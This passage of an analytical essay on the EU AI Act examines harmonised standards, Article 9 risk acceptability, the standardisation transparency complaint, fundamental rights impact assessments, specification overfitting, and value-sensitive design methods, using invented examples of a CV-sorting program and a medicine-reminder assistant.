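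Both sides can use this episode. Defenders can say that the Act needed no new principle, since it already included dignity, its bans are regularly reviewed, and the EU turned dignity into an enforceable rule within a year of the Grok scandal. The debate also suggests that arguments about respect can persuade legislators. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament responsible for the AI Omnibus, as saying that these systems strip real people's clothes "to humiliate them, degrade them, and objectify them".

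Critics can reply that the words about dignity had been in Recital 27 since 2024 and prevented none of this. Apps that make people in photographs appear naked had existed since at least 2019, so the EU could have foreseen the problem before the scandal. By the time the ban applied, many women and girls had already seen such pictures of themselves. A team could have found the fault in 2025, without a new law, by asking whether the people in the photographs would agree to the edits.

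The critics have a stronger case than the defenders on design, but a weaker one on what a legislature can do. The ban could also serve as a model for regulating companion apps. A rule against pressing adults to stay after they have said goodbye would be about as narrow as the ban, and would not require proof of significant harm. An authority could check compliance much as De Freitas and colleagues tested apps, by saying goodbye 200 times and reading the replies. One app, Flourish, passed that test even though no such law required it to.

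## Do standards and assessments carry values into design?

For high-risk systems, the Act relies on technical standards to turn its articles into instructions that engineers can follow. For example, Article 14 requires the CV-sorting program to allow effective human oversight, but a developer can't tell from the article whether a particular interface meets that requirement. The people who write the standards decide part of that, and the company's staff decide the rest.

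### From an article to a test

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write those for the AI Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Companies may use other methods, but then they don't get this presumption.

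Human oversight is a good example of how a legal requirement becomes a design decision. There is no harmonised standard on it yet, so the last three steps here are invented:

1. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system.
2. The Commission asks for a standard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists human oversight as one of ten subjects and calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.
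3. The standard requires providers to test whether users notice the system's mistakes.
4. The software company writes a procedure that names who runs the test and who can stop a release.
5. Testers plant 50 errors in a ranking of applicants, and recruiters find 35 of them.

Somebody has to decide whether 70% is effective oversight, and therefore how many wrongly rejected applicants the company may overlook. The choice of which errors to plant matters just as much. If the testers plant only absurd ones, such as a welder ranked first for a nursing job, the recruiters will do well, but the result will be little evidence of whether they would notice an applicant whose two-year gap has a good explanation. Both choices involve values, even if the test report presents them as technical details.

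The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, made a similar point in a September 2025 letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Ombudsman wrote that CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should be designed and used. She added that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way for a company to show that it complies.

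The European Commission reviews each standard before listing it, using a checklist it describes in its reply to the Ombudsman. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should avoid interpreting the law. The first two criteria are sensible, since a company and an inspector need to get the same result from the same test. But they favour values that are easy to measure. They are easy to meet for an error rate, but would probably be hard to meet for a requirement not to humiliate rejected applicants. The third criterion seems almost impossible to meet in full, because nobody can write a test for "effective" oversight without deciding what the word means.

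### When is a remaining risk "acceptable"?

"Acceptable" in Article 9 is the most openly moral word in the design requirements. The article requires the provider first to remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. The provider then adds controls for the risks it can't remove, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Finally, it must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article sets no threshold for acceptability and does not specify to whom the risk must be acceptable.

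Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply through the CV-sorting program, 300 of them disabled, and the company can choose between these versions:

| | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 200 | 120 |
| Disabled applicants among them | 6 | 60 |
| Share of disabled applicants wrongly rejected | 2% | 20% |
| Share of other applicants wrongly rejected | 2% | 0.6% |

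Version Y makes fewer mistakes, but half of them affect a small group. Equality law may well rule it out, although it would rank higher under a risk procedure that only counted errors.

The standards bodies have tried to prevent such crude counting. Their draft definition of severity covers the number of people affected, the nature and strength of the harm, whether it can be remedied, and whether it falls on children or others disproportionately at risk. A team that used this list would at least notice the problem with version Y. The definition does not set a weight for each factor, so two honest teams could still reach different conclusions about a less extreme case.

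Article 9 also limits the risks it covers to those that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. The limit has a sensible purpose, since a software company can't prevent every bad decision by an employer and might otherwise be held responsible for problems across the whole labour market.

Some objections concern whether a system should exist. If ranking people by machine fails to respect them as individuals, as Seymour and colleagues suggest, no change to the interface will help. Read literally, Article 9 then leaves this objection out of the risk assessment because design can't solve it. This supports the HEAT toolkit's requirement that a team first justify using AI at all. The Commission's request to the standards bodies has a similar limit, since it covers risks that arise from the design and development of systems "in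 view of their intended purpose" and takes that purpose as given.

Defenders can reply that a provider who can't bring a risk down to an acceptable level may not sell the system, so Article 9 can stop a product. That is true of a risk that design reduces but not enough, and much less clear for one that design can't reduce at all. Their better reply is that the legislature has already decided which products may be built, by banning some uses in Article 5 and permitting others under conditions. Elected politicians are arguably better placed than a software company to decide whether machines may rank job applicants. This is a good reason for the law to be written as it is, but it means that a designer may complete an honest risk file without ever considering whether the product is a good idea.

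### One standard out of ten subjects

The standards meant to make "acceptable" and "effective" more specific are late. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. In September 2024, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission issued a new request on 23 June 2025 with a deadline of 31 August, which they also missed.

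They approved the first standard, EN 18286, in June 2026 and published it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. The standard covers quality management, one of the ten subjects in the request. Standards on the other subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, are still in development.

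Article 17 of the Act covers quality management, which is how a provider organises its work. None of the design requirements in Articles 9 to 15 has its own harmonised standard yet. The maker of the CV-sorting program can now get official help with organising its compliance work, but not with deciding how much bias is acceptable.

A year remains before the high-risk duties apply to hiring software. That may be enough time, but EN 18286 took about four months from approval to publication in the Official Journal, and companies then need time to change their products. The Commission's request, as issued, expires on 28 February 2027. If the standards fail, the Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

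### What the quality management standard requires

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything" and gives companies a concrete framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft that the standards bodies circulated for comment in October 2025, is more restrained, though the final version may differ in details.

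Under the draft, a provider must identify the legal requirements for its systems and write a strategy for meeting them. Managers set a quality policy and assign responsibilities. The provider also needs procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. It can choose how to show compliance with each legal requirement, including by a method of its own. In the draft's example, a company that makes AI fall detectors develops its own technical solution after studying the risks in depth.

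ISO 9001, the best-known international standard for quality management, includes customers' expectations in its definition of quality. The draft replaces these with fulfilling regulatory requirements, which a note specifies as compliance with the AI Act. This has an advantage for job applicants, since the customers of a hiring program are employers, who may expect a cheap and fast program above all. But a company can also meet this definition perfectly while ignoring every value that the law leaves out.

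The draft has no clause devoted to ethics. The word "ethical" occurs in a note to the definitions, which mentions testing in real conditions "in accordance with applicable ethical and regulatory requirements". No clause heading refers to fairness, dignity or well-being, although one refers to environmental sustainability.

The draft gives fundamental rights a much larger place. It counts interference with a person's rights as harm, and harm can be psychological or societal as well as physical. Affected persons include those affected only indirectly, such as rejected applicants who never use the program. An annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights, and a note on checking risk controls suggests consulting affected people or organisations that represent them, as well as independent experts. However, the annex is informative, so a company can comply with the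 standard without following it, and the note lists only what such checks "can include".

A conscientious team could use these clauses to invite some rejected applicants to discuss the program, record their objections and change the design. A less conscientious team could apparently satisfy the same clauses with well-kept documents, as long as these covered the rights that the law protects. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, says the committee's standards focus on procedure and documentation. It suggests that the Commission use common specifications to address safety and rights concerns that the standards miss, and that a benchmarking institute supply more substantive standards.

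Some of this emphasis was unavoidable in a standard about management. In its checklist, the Commission prefers requirements on a product's design and properties to requirements on a company's competence or resources, so the later standards should be more concrete, though this is uncertain. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

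Many companies use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and wanted it to count for Article 17 of the AI Act. After reviewing it, the Commission refused because of "foundational differences" over the purpose of the management system and the meaning of risk. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty that may affect an organisation's own objectives, whereas under the AI Act it concerns harm to other people. The choice of definition therefore determines whose interests a company has to examine. If a company unfairly rejects an applicant, ISO's definition covers the risk of a lawsuit, while the Act's covers the unfair rejection itself, even if the applicant never finds out about it.

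### The complaint about who writes the standards

If standards involve choices about values, it matters who writes them. The experts who do this belong to JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the committee's work and that the public could not see whom its members represented. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

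The group based its legal argument on a position of the EU's Court of Justice, which has held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group argued that if a standard is law, the process for writing it should be as open as other lawmaking.

The Commission rejected the comparison. A draft standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal lists it, so in the Commission's view the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that earn money from standards, and releasing preparatory documents could harm their commercial interests. The Commission also opposed applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups. Those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and so remove much of the technical knowledge the committee needs.

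It also disputed the claim that industry dominates. A questionnaire in March 2025 indicated that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers, who advise on the law but do not vote or write the text. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and an organisation for small businesses chairs the working group on risk and quality management standards. The EU helps to pay for such participation. Its operating grants for all standardisation work average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions.

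CEN and CENELEC said they had done more to inform the public than was usual for other standards. They pointed to a website, a newsletter and the public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment on a finished draft. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for stronger consumer protection.

The questionnaire is weaker evidence than it first appears. The category of independents could include consultants, and the complaint was partly about consultants whose clients are unknown. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the member list there shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal other people's affiliations without consent when they use information from outside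 the official minutes. Counting members also doesn't measure influence. An engineer whose employer pays for two days a week on the committee can usually achieve more than a volunteer who attends when possible. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make participation difficult for civil society groups.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency is important when standards play a key role in implementing EU law, and suggested several ways the Commission could encourage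 the standards bodies to be more open. Two days later, her office made this request the headline of a news release, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

In the Ombudsman's view, the Commission did its job, but the campaigners were right that the process is too closed. The Ombudsman has no power over private standards bodies, so the decision covers only the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether industry has too much influence on the text of the standards. Outsiders will find that hard to judge as long as they can't see who argued for which clause.

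More openness would also leave a deeper objection in place, which is that unelected standards bodies are making moral choices. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for EU laws specific enough to leave standards bodies little discretion, and proposes checking new bills to make sure they don't delegate lawmaking. This would give more of the moral choices to elected politicians. It would be difficult for AI, because a threshold written into a law could be out of date before the law applied. As a possible compromise, the legislature could decide whose interests count and which harms are intolerable, and engineers could work out how to test for them. Parliament's rejected article on general principles would have gone some way towards this, because standards bodies would have had to treat its six principles as objectives.

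### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Standards mostly guide the provider, but Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set prices and assess risks for life and health insurance. It does not apply to systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks.

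An ordinary private employer is not on the list. A city council that bought the CV-sorting program would have to assess its effects on applicants' rights, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it used the program on far more people. The supermarket would still have the other duties of a deployer, such as assigning trained staff to oversee the system.

The assessment has to contain:

- a description of the process in which the deployer will use the system,
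- how long and how often it will use it,
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected,
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information,
- how human oversight will work, and
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The third and fourth items are probably the most useful for the city council. Someone would have to write down that the program may disadvantage people with career breaks, and that many of them are women or carers. The council might then have a person read those applications, or buy a different program.

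But the list requires the deployer to describe risks more than to judge them. The deployer does not have to show that the system is necessary or proportionate, as it would have under the regime proposed by Yeung and colleagues, or to abandon the system if the risks are serious. Nor does it have to consult the people affected. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has made, which saves work but makes it easier to copy a document without considering local circumstances.

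The timing of the assessment also limits its effect on design. The council carries out the assessment after the program is finished and usually can't change the code, so its influence comes from being a customer. If several large councils refused to buy the program until it let applicants explain gaps in their CVs, the software company would have a commercial reason to add this feature. A single small council would have little chance of getting the same change.

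Deployers have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit a completed template, which the Act requires the AI Office to develop as a questionnaire. The choice of questions will matter a lot, because a deployer can easily answer "no" to "Does the system affect human dignity?" but would find it harder to say, without checking, how a rejected applicant can reach a person and how long this takes.

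The duty to submit an assessment is part of the postponed high-risk rules, so no deployer has had to do it yet, and nobody can study the quality of official assessments. In the earlier pilot of the EU experts' checklist, most respondents were baffled by the request to consider fundamental rights, which suggests that many deployers will need help. An authority that received hundreds of nearly identical questionnaires would learn very little from them.

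### Meeting the target but missing the purpose

Even a good standard can fail once engineers optimise for it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers have to translate broad requirements such as fairness and robustness into metrics, each of which captures only part of what people meant. Specification overfitting happens when a system is optimised so heavily for a metric that it does worse on the broader requirement or on its task.

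A common fairness test changes one detail and checks whether the result changes. The makers of the CV-sorting program might take 1,000 CVs, make a copy of each with a man's name in place of a woman's, and compare the scores. If the scores differ in 300 pairs, the team might train the program on those pairs until it gives both versions the same score, then record a perfect result.

The program has learned to ignore names, but it may still mark people down for a career break or for playing in a women's football team, because both CVs in a pair included the same details. Real CVs from women and men differ in many such details, so a woman may be no better off than before. She could be worse off if the company now trusts the program more and has stopped looking for other signs of bias.

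A team can overfit to a fairness test while sincerely trying to make its program fair, unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who deliberately wrote software that recognised an official test. Punishing bad intentions therefore won't prevent this kind of overfitting.

Some features of the Act may encourage the problem. Under Article 9, providers define their metrics and thresholds before testing, so they can't pick whichever measure looks best afterwards. But developers can train a system to meet targets they know in advance. Reproducible tests have the same drawback, particularly if a system that passes them is presumed lawful.

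Abandoning metrics would be worse, since a company could then call any program fair and nobody could check. Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 research papers that proposed or optimised such metrics. Most reported more than one, which helps, but few discussed what role the metrics should play in development or stated the assumptions behind them. A standard could require providers to do both. The record for the name test would then have to state, for example, that the test does not detect bias through career breaks, so a reviewer would know to check for that separately.

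Inspectors could also use tests that the company has not seen. A market authority might prepare new pairs of CVs each year, varying the reason for a career break one year and the applicant's hobbies the next, and publish them only after the inspection. The company could not have trained its program on those pairs before the inspection, and others could repeat the test afterwards.

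## Do methods for designing with values make up the difference?

An unseen test helps only if someone has thought of the right thing to test for. Since the 1990s, design researchers have been developing methods for finding out what matters to the people a technology affects and turning it into features engineers can build. Four of these methods could fill gaps in the AI Act: value-sensitive design, value-based engineering, Ethics by Design, and design for human rights. They differ mainly in whether a team gets its values from the people affected, moral theories, a fixed list, or the law.

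To compare them, suppose a company is planning a voice assistant for older people who live alone. At set times it tells them which tablet to take, and a little later it asks whether they have taken it. A relative can see the answers in an app. This example is invented, including everything the company learns about the assistant below.

The Act's requirements for this product depend partly on whether it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval. If it doesn't, the company mostly has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and avoid manipulation likely to cause significant harm. If it does, the high-risk requirements will apply from August 2028. The comparisons below assume this stricter case. The company would then have to manage risks to users' health and rights, use data that represents older people's voices, keep logs and reach a suitable level of accuracy. If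 it did no more than comply, it would probably end up with an assistant that understands its users, names the right tablet at the right time and says that it is a machine.

### Value-sensitive design: asking the people affected

Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, count as a value anything that matters to people in how they live, and pay most attention to moral concerns. Value-sensitive design, which Friedman and others have developed since the mid-1990s, combines three kinds of work:

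- Conceptual: work out whom the technology affects and which values are at stake, and define those values.
- Empirical: use interviews, surveys or trials to find out how people experience the technology.
- Technical: study existing technology or build something new, and see which values it supports or hinders.

Designers can start with any of these and are supposed to go back and forth between them. They look for direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are affected by it.

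For the medicine assistant, the direct stakeholders are the older user and the relative with the app. Home carers, pharmacists and visitors are indirect stakeholders. The team interviews some people from each group. One man says his friends come round to play cards, and he would hate them to hear an announcement about his bladder tablets. The team calls this value discretion and writes a requirement that the assistant must not reveal to anyone else in the room which medicine the user takes. It then builds a version that plays a chime the user has picked and names the tablet only if the user asks. To test this, the company installs the assistant in 20 homes for a month and asks visitors what they noticed. It also counts missed doses, because a chime may be easier to ignore than a voice.

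A careful company could have found this problem just by complying with the Act, since Article 9 covers risks to privacy. But it would more likely have thought of stored recordings than of a card game, and the Act gives it no general duty to interview anyone before selling the product.

In the interviews, a daughter also wants an immediate message whenever her mother misses a dose, but her mother doesn't want her daughter to watch her. Researchers in this field call this a value tension. One technique for dealing with it, "value dams and flows", is to ask everyone about each possible feature, drop those that even a few people strongly oppose, and favour those that many people like. Designers would probably drop instant messages because mothers would strongly oppose them, but might keep a message sent after two missed doses in a row.

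### Value-based engineering: three moral theories and a register

In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) admire value-sensitive design but think it doesn't give companies enough of a process to follow. Their alternative, value-based engineering, works with IEEE 7000, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Winkler was a member. IEEE 7000 is not one of the AI Act's harmonised standards.

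They object that most lists of principles only help to avoid harm, and that a list written for all AI misses values that matter in a particular product. In 2017, when a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa replied, "I wish I had arms to cuddle you." The Russian assistant from Yandex replied, "No one said life is a fun event." The first answer expresses compassion and the second mental toughness. Neither value appears on the usual lists, though a child who grows up with one of these assistants may hear many such answers.

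A company that uses the method appoints a Value Lead, who knows enough about both ethics and engineering to guide the process. The team and a broad group of people affected then answer three questions, each based on a moral theory:

- Utilitarianism: what good and bad effects would the system have if it were in use on a large scale?
- Virtue ethics: how would it affect people's character in the long run?
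- Duty ethics: which of the team's own principles does it touch that are important enough to preserve in society?

For the medicine assistant, the answers might be that people would miss fewer doses, that they might lose the habit of remembering their tablets, and that nobody should lie to get them to take one.

The team groups the answers into core values and adds whatever the law and the philosophical literature say about each. For privacy, people usually mention only a few of the points that data protection law covers. Managers and representatives of the people affected then rank the core values. After that, the engineers write requirements, ask what could stop the system from meeting them, and add a control against each threat. A numbered Value Register records the whole chain, so that the company can later find out why it built a feature. One entry might look like this:

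| Part of the entry | Medicine assistant |
|---|---|
| Core value | Independence |
| What it means here | Users keep the habit of remembering their own tablets |
| Requirement | The share of doses that users remember without help falls by no more than five percentage points in three months |
| Threat | The assistant always speaks first, so users stop trying to remember |
| Control | It waits 20 minutes and stays silent if the user has already opened the pillbox |
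| Test | The pillbox records two weeks without any reminders, and the company compares them with the third month |

A 20-minute wait would be wrong for some medicines, such as those for Parkinson's disease, where timing can matter a lot. Value-based engineering has a stricter path for such cases. The team estimates how likely and how serious each threat is, chooses controls to match and documents the remaining risk.

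The Act alone would hardly have led to the 20-minute wait. A missed dose is a risk to health, but losing the skill of remembering one's tablets is hard to see as a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the company measured only how many tablets people took on time, an assistant that always spoke first would probably look better.

### Ethics by Design: a fixed list turned into tasks

Few engineers have any training in moral philosophy, and Ethics by Design gives them tasks to carry out instead of questions to debate. As Moraes (2026) explains in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, it gained prominence through two EU-funded research projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, and Brey and Dainow published an updated version in 2023. The Commission recommends it, without requiring it, to AI projects that go through the ethics review of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The procedure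 has five steps:

1. Compare the purpose of the system with six values, and reconsider the project if they conflict.
2. Turn the values into requirements for this particular system.
3. Turn the requirements into specific design tasks.
4. Decide where each task belongs in the company's usual way of working.
5. Carry out the tasks and test the result.

The Commission's 2021 guidance spreads 63 tasks over the development of a system, from setting its objectives to final testing. If a test shows that the system doesn't meet an ethical requirement, the team treats this like any other bug. The team refers new or unusual problems to an ethicist.

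The six values are human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability with oversight. Their wording comes from the same 2019 guidelines as Recital 27, so a team that uses them will rarely find a value missing from the recital. But some of the requirements are much stricter than the Act. For example, they bar designers from building systems to coerce, deceive or manipulate people, or to create addiction, with no exception for cases where the harm is small. The companion apps' guilt-inducing goodbyes would not meet these requirements even where the Act allows them.

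For the medicine assistant, the team turns the value of human agency into a requirement not to pressure a user who declines a dose. They build a version that gives the doctor's reason once, records "declined" and drops the subject. Testers then refuse 200 times in different words, and the team treats any threat, false claim or appeal to guilt as a bug. The Act's manipulation ban would probably have let the company keep a line such as "Your daughter will be so disappointed", which might get more people to take their tablets.

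Ethics by Design adds less on transparency, because Article 50 already requires the company to make clear that the assistant is a machine. The method does add a test of whether users have understood this, which is useful if a user's grandson set up the device and clicked through the notice.

### Design for human rights: starting from the Charter

Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, take their highest values from the EU Charter: human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. They treat these as moral values and do not limit them to what courts have decided, so a team can end up with requirements that go beyond the law.

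To turn these values into a product, the team draws a "values hierarchy", in which each value leads to norms and each norm to requirements. In their example, privacy might mean that people can consent to the use of their data and have it erased, and that the data stays confidential. Consent might then require an explicit opt-in. None of these steps is a logical deduction. Someone who thinks that privacy means something else in a bedroom than in a bank can point to the step they reject, and the team has to discuss it with the people affected.

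Aizenberg and van den Hoven also borrow a way of deciding which parts of an activity a machine should take over. Suppose a hospital considers using a robot to lift patients out of bed. The goal is to get the patient safely into a wheelchair, but a hospital that looked only at this goal would miss that a nurse and patient also get to know each other during the lifting. Patients who trust their nurse are more likely to be honest about their symptoms and take their medication.

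The same may be true of a reminder. Suppose a woman's daughter rings every evening at eight to ask about the tablets, and in these calls she has twice heard that her mother felt dizzy. The team could draw this part of the hierarchy:

- Value: solidarity, which serves human dignity.
- Norm: the assistant does not replace human contact that its user relies on.
- Requirement: before installation, the company finds out who reminds the user now, and leaves those occasions alone.
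- Feature: at eight o'clock the assistant offers to ring the daughter and does not announce the tablet.
- Test: the company counts calls and visits before installation and three months later, and asks the family whether they still hear about side effects.

None of the Act's design requirements clearly covers this. Recital 27 mentions effects on individuals and society, but Article 9 would require the company to look for risks in the reminder as planned, and it is easy to overlook a call that no longer happens. If the calls stopped in most homes whatever the team tried, Aizenberg and van den Hoven would want the team to admit that AI does harm here and abandon the product. They compare such a product to a bridge or an aeroplane that fails certification.

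### Which source of values should come first?

The four results above differ partly because of how the example was set up. A good interviewer could have heard about the evening calls, and a team that answered the utilitarian question carefully might have thought of the card game. The methods also overlap. Teams using Ethics by Design are supposed to involve outsiders when they set objectives, and value-based engineering brings in the law after the interviews.

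A student exercise in Vienna suggests that the order still matters. Spiekermann and Winkler describe two groups who analysed a system for tracking customers' location inside a fashion shop for older people. One group had read a list of principles that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. The other group talked to customers in the shop without having read the list, and found that they mostly wanted help, such as an assistant who came quickly, and cared less about privacy if they got it.

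This is a good argument for visiting the shop, but a weaker one against the list. The customers knew far more about shopping there than the students did, but they may not have known what a company can do with months of location data. Spiekermann and Winkler's value-based engineering corrects for this, but it also relies on a list, since managers have to consider laws and ethical guidelines when they rank the values. Privacy may then move above helpfulness.

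The methods mainly disagree about what to do when the people affected don't care about something that the law or a moral theory protects. Suppose most users of the medicine assistant don't mind if the company keeps recordings of their voices forever. In value-sensitive design, this counts as strong evidence about what privacy means to them, though the designers may challenge it. In design for human rights, users can help interpret privacy, but they can't decide that it doesn't need protecting.

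*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) cites critics who say that without a moral theory, the values a team collects are only people's preferences. That seems true of some interviews, but a moral theory does not solve the problem by itself, because moral theories disagree. Moraes notes that a utilitarian might accept a bias that harms a minority if it benefits everyone else enough. Value-based engineering partly avoids this disagreement by using the theories to find values and not to choose between them, but the disagreement can return when managers rank the values.

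### Do teams find more values?

The most detailed evidence comes from Bednar and Spiekermann, who compared their approach with product roadmapping, which is how companies usually plan which features to add and when. They worked with 71 master's students in Vienna and three products: an app that organises bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear and a telemedicine system. The telemedicine students worked in teams, so there were 54 sets of results.

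The students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and wrote a roadmap based on new technology, competitors and what users presumably needed. Some weeks later they had six hours on the three moral theories and analysed the same product again. The researchers counted an idea from this second task only if the same student or team had not already mentioned it.

| Average per student or team | Roadmap | New in the ethical analysis |
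|---|---|---|
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Harmful effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The ethical analysis also produced more unusual ideas. Students wondered whether patients who can always reach a doctor online would become impatient, and whether a child with a digital companion would be less brave without it.

These differences are large, even though counting only new ideas made it harder for the ethical analysis to do well. But two other features of the study may have favored the ethical analysis. Students were asked to list harms in the ethical analysis but not in the roadmapping task, so the result of ten against zero may mostly show that students list harms when asked. Everyone also did the ethical analysis second, after they had already thought about the product for some time. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge this problem with the order. A better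 comparison would give another group the same extra hours to list everything that could go wrong, without using any moral theory.

Students had the most new ideas about values when using utilitarianism, 9.3 on average, compared with 5.9 for virtue ethics and 2.5 for duty ethics. But they used utilitarianism first, so they could already list the obvious ideas there. They found 44 of their 47 virtues using virtue ethics, which suggests that it draws attention to something the other theories miss, although it was also the only part of the task about character.

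The students almost completely overlooked the environment, which accounted for about 1% of the value ideas in the ethical analysis. They could have mentioned the electronic waste from a smart teddy bear, for example. The fixed list in Recital 27 would have helped them, because it includes environmental well-being. This study shows that people can miss values when they work without a list, although the fashion shop exercise shows that a list can also hide some.

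### Do they build better systems?

The students wrote down product features that might support or protect each value, but they didn't build anything, and nobody checked whether the features would work. Thinking of 18 values may not change the teddy bear a team builds.

There is some evidence that people do behave like this. Bednar reports in a dissertation that participants stayed optimistic about the technology they had analysed and largely ignored critical arguments they had written down themselves. This is probably the most important finding about these methods, because it suggests that people can notice a problem and still not act on it. It also fits the experiments on codes of ethics, in which reading about values did not measurably change what developers said they would do.

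Value-sensitive design is older, so it should have produced more finished systems. In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) found 219 accessible publications from 1996 to 2016 that used the term or appeared on the method's website. Most discussed values or methods. Only 17 developed technology using all three of the method's kinds of work (conceptual, empirical and technical). The technologies included travel aids for blind people, a tool for managing browser cookies and a phone system for parents to keep track of teenagers. Only four of the 17 reported going back and forth between the three kinds of work, which is supposed to be central to the method.

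The review covers only what researchers reported, so some teams may have iterated without writing about it. It also didn't compare the finished products with ordinary ones. Winkler and Spiekermann call for best-practice examples whose long-term effects have been evaluated.

The case studies of value-based engineering are closer to commercial work. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways the platform might violate values and 63 values it might promote. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform for young people, who would "definitely use it again", said the method brought an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system". This suggests the method can change a design a great deal, but the figure is one manager's estimate, given in an interview with one of the method's developers. A large change in design also doesn't always make a system better for its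 users.

A convincing trial would have to test the products in people's homes. Suppose 20 teams receive the same brief for a medicine assistant. Ten, chosen at random, use value-based engineering, and the others spend the same number of hours on ordinary user research and a list of possible harms. Older people then use the assistants at home for six months. Researchers who don't know which team built which assistant compare missed doses, complaints, contact with relatives and how many people have unplugged the device. The trial would be expensive, but it could show whether the extra values make a difference to users.

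### Who gets a say?

The people a team consults largely determine which values it finds. Older people who volunteer for a workshop on voice assistants are probably healthier and more comfortable with technology than those who don't. People with dementia may need the medicine assistant most, but a relative will often speak for them, and that relative may want more monitoring than they do. Only three of the 17 projects in Winkler and Spiekermann's review described a specific or repeatable way of identifying stakeholders, and seven reported basic facts about them, such as their age.

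Friedman and colleagues reply that designers should justify whom they include and whom they leave out, and be open about their own values. Aizenberg and van den Hoven add that a team should notice when someone in the group falls silent, then step back and make sure everyone can speak. This is good advice, but an outsider would find it hard to check whether a team had followed it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave open who should choose the participants, how to tell whether they agree and when the team has consulted enough. They suggest that case studies could help answer these questions, and ask whether an outside body should certify the process.

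Even a well-chosen group may have little power. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* treats accounting for power as an unmet challenge for the method. If a health insurer pays for the medicine assistant and wants to know who skips their tablets, the company has a strong reason to listen to the insurer, no matter how many users object. Design justice addresses this more directly by giving the people who may be harmed a leading role in design.

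### Who decides when values conflict?

A longer list of values also contains more possible conflicts. Seven of the 17 projects that Winkler and Spiekermann reviewed recognised tensions between values, but the review found only one structured method for dealing with them, value dams and flows. Ethics by Design mostly leaves each organisation to decide what a value means for its product.

Value-based engineering goes further. Under IEEE 7000, managers and representatives of the people affected rank the core values by seven criteria. For example, the system should be good for society, avoid unnecessary harm and damage the environment as little as possible. The organisation must also not treat people merely as a means, and its leaders must be able to take responsibility for the ranking according to their own principles.

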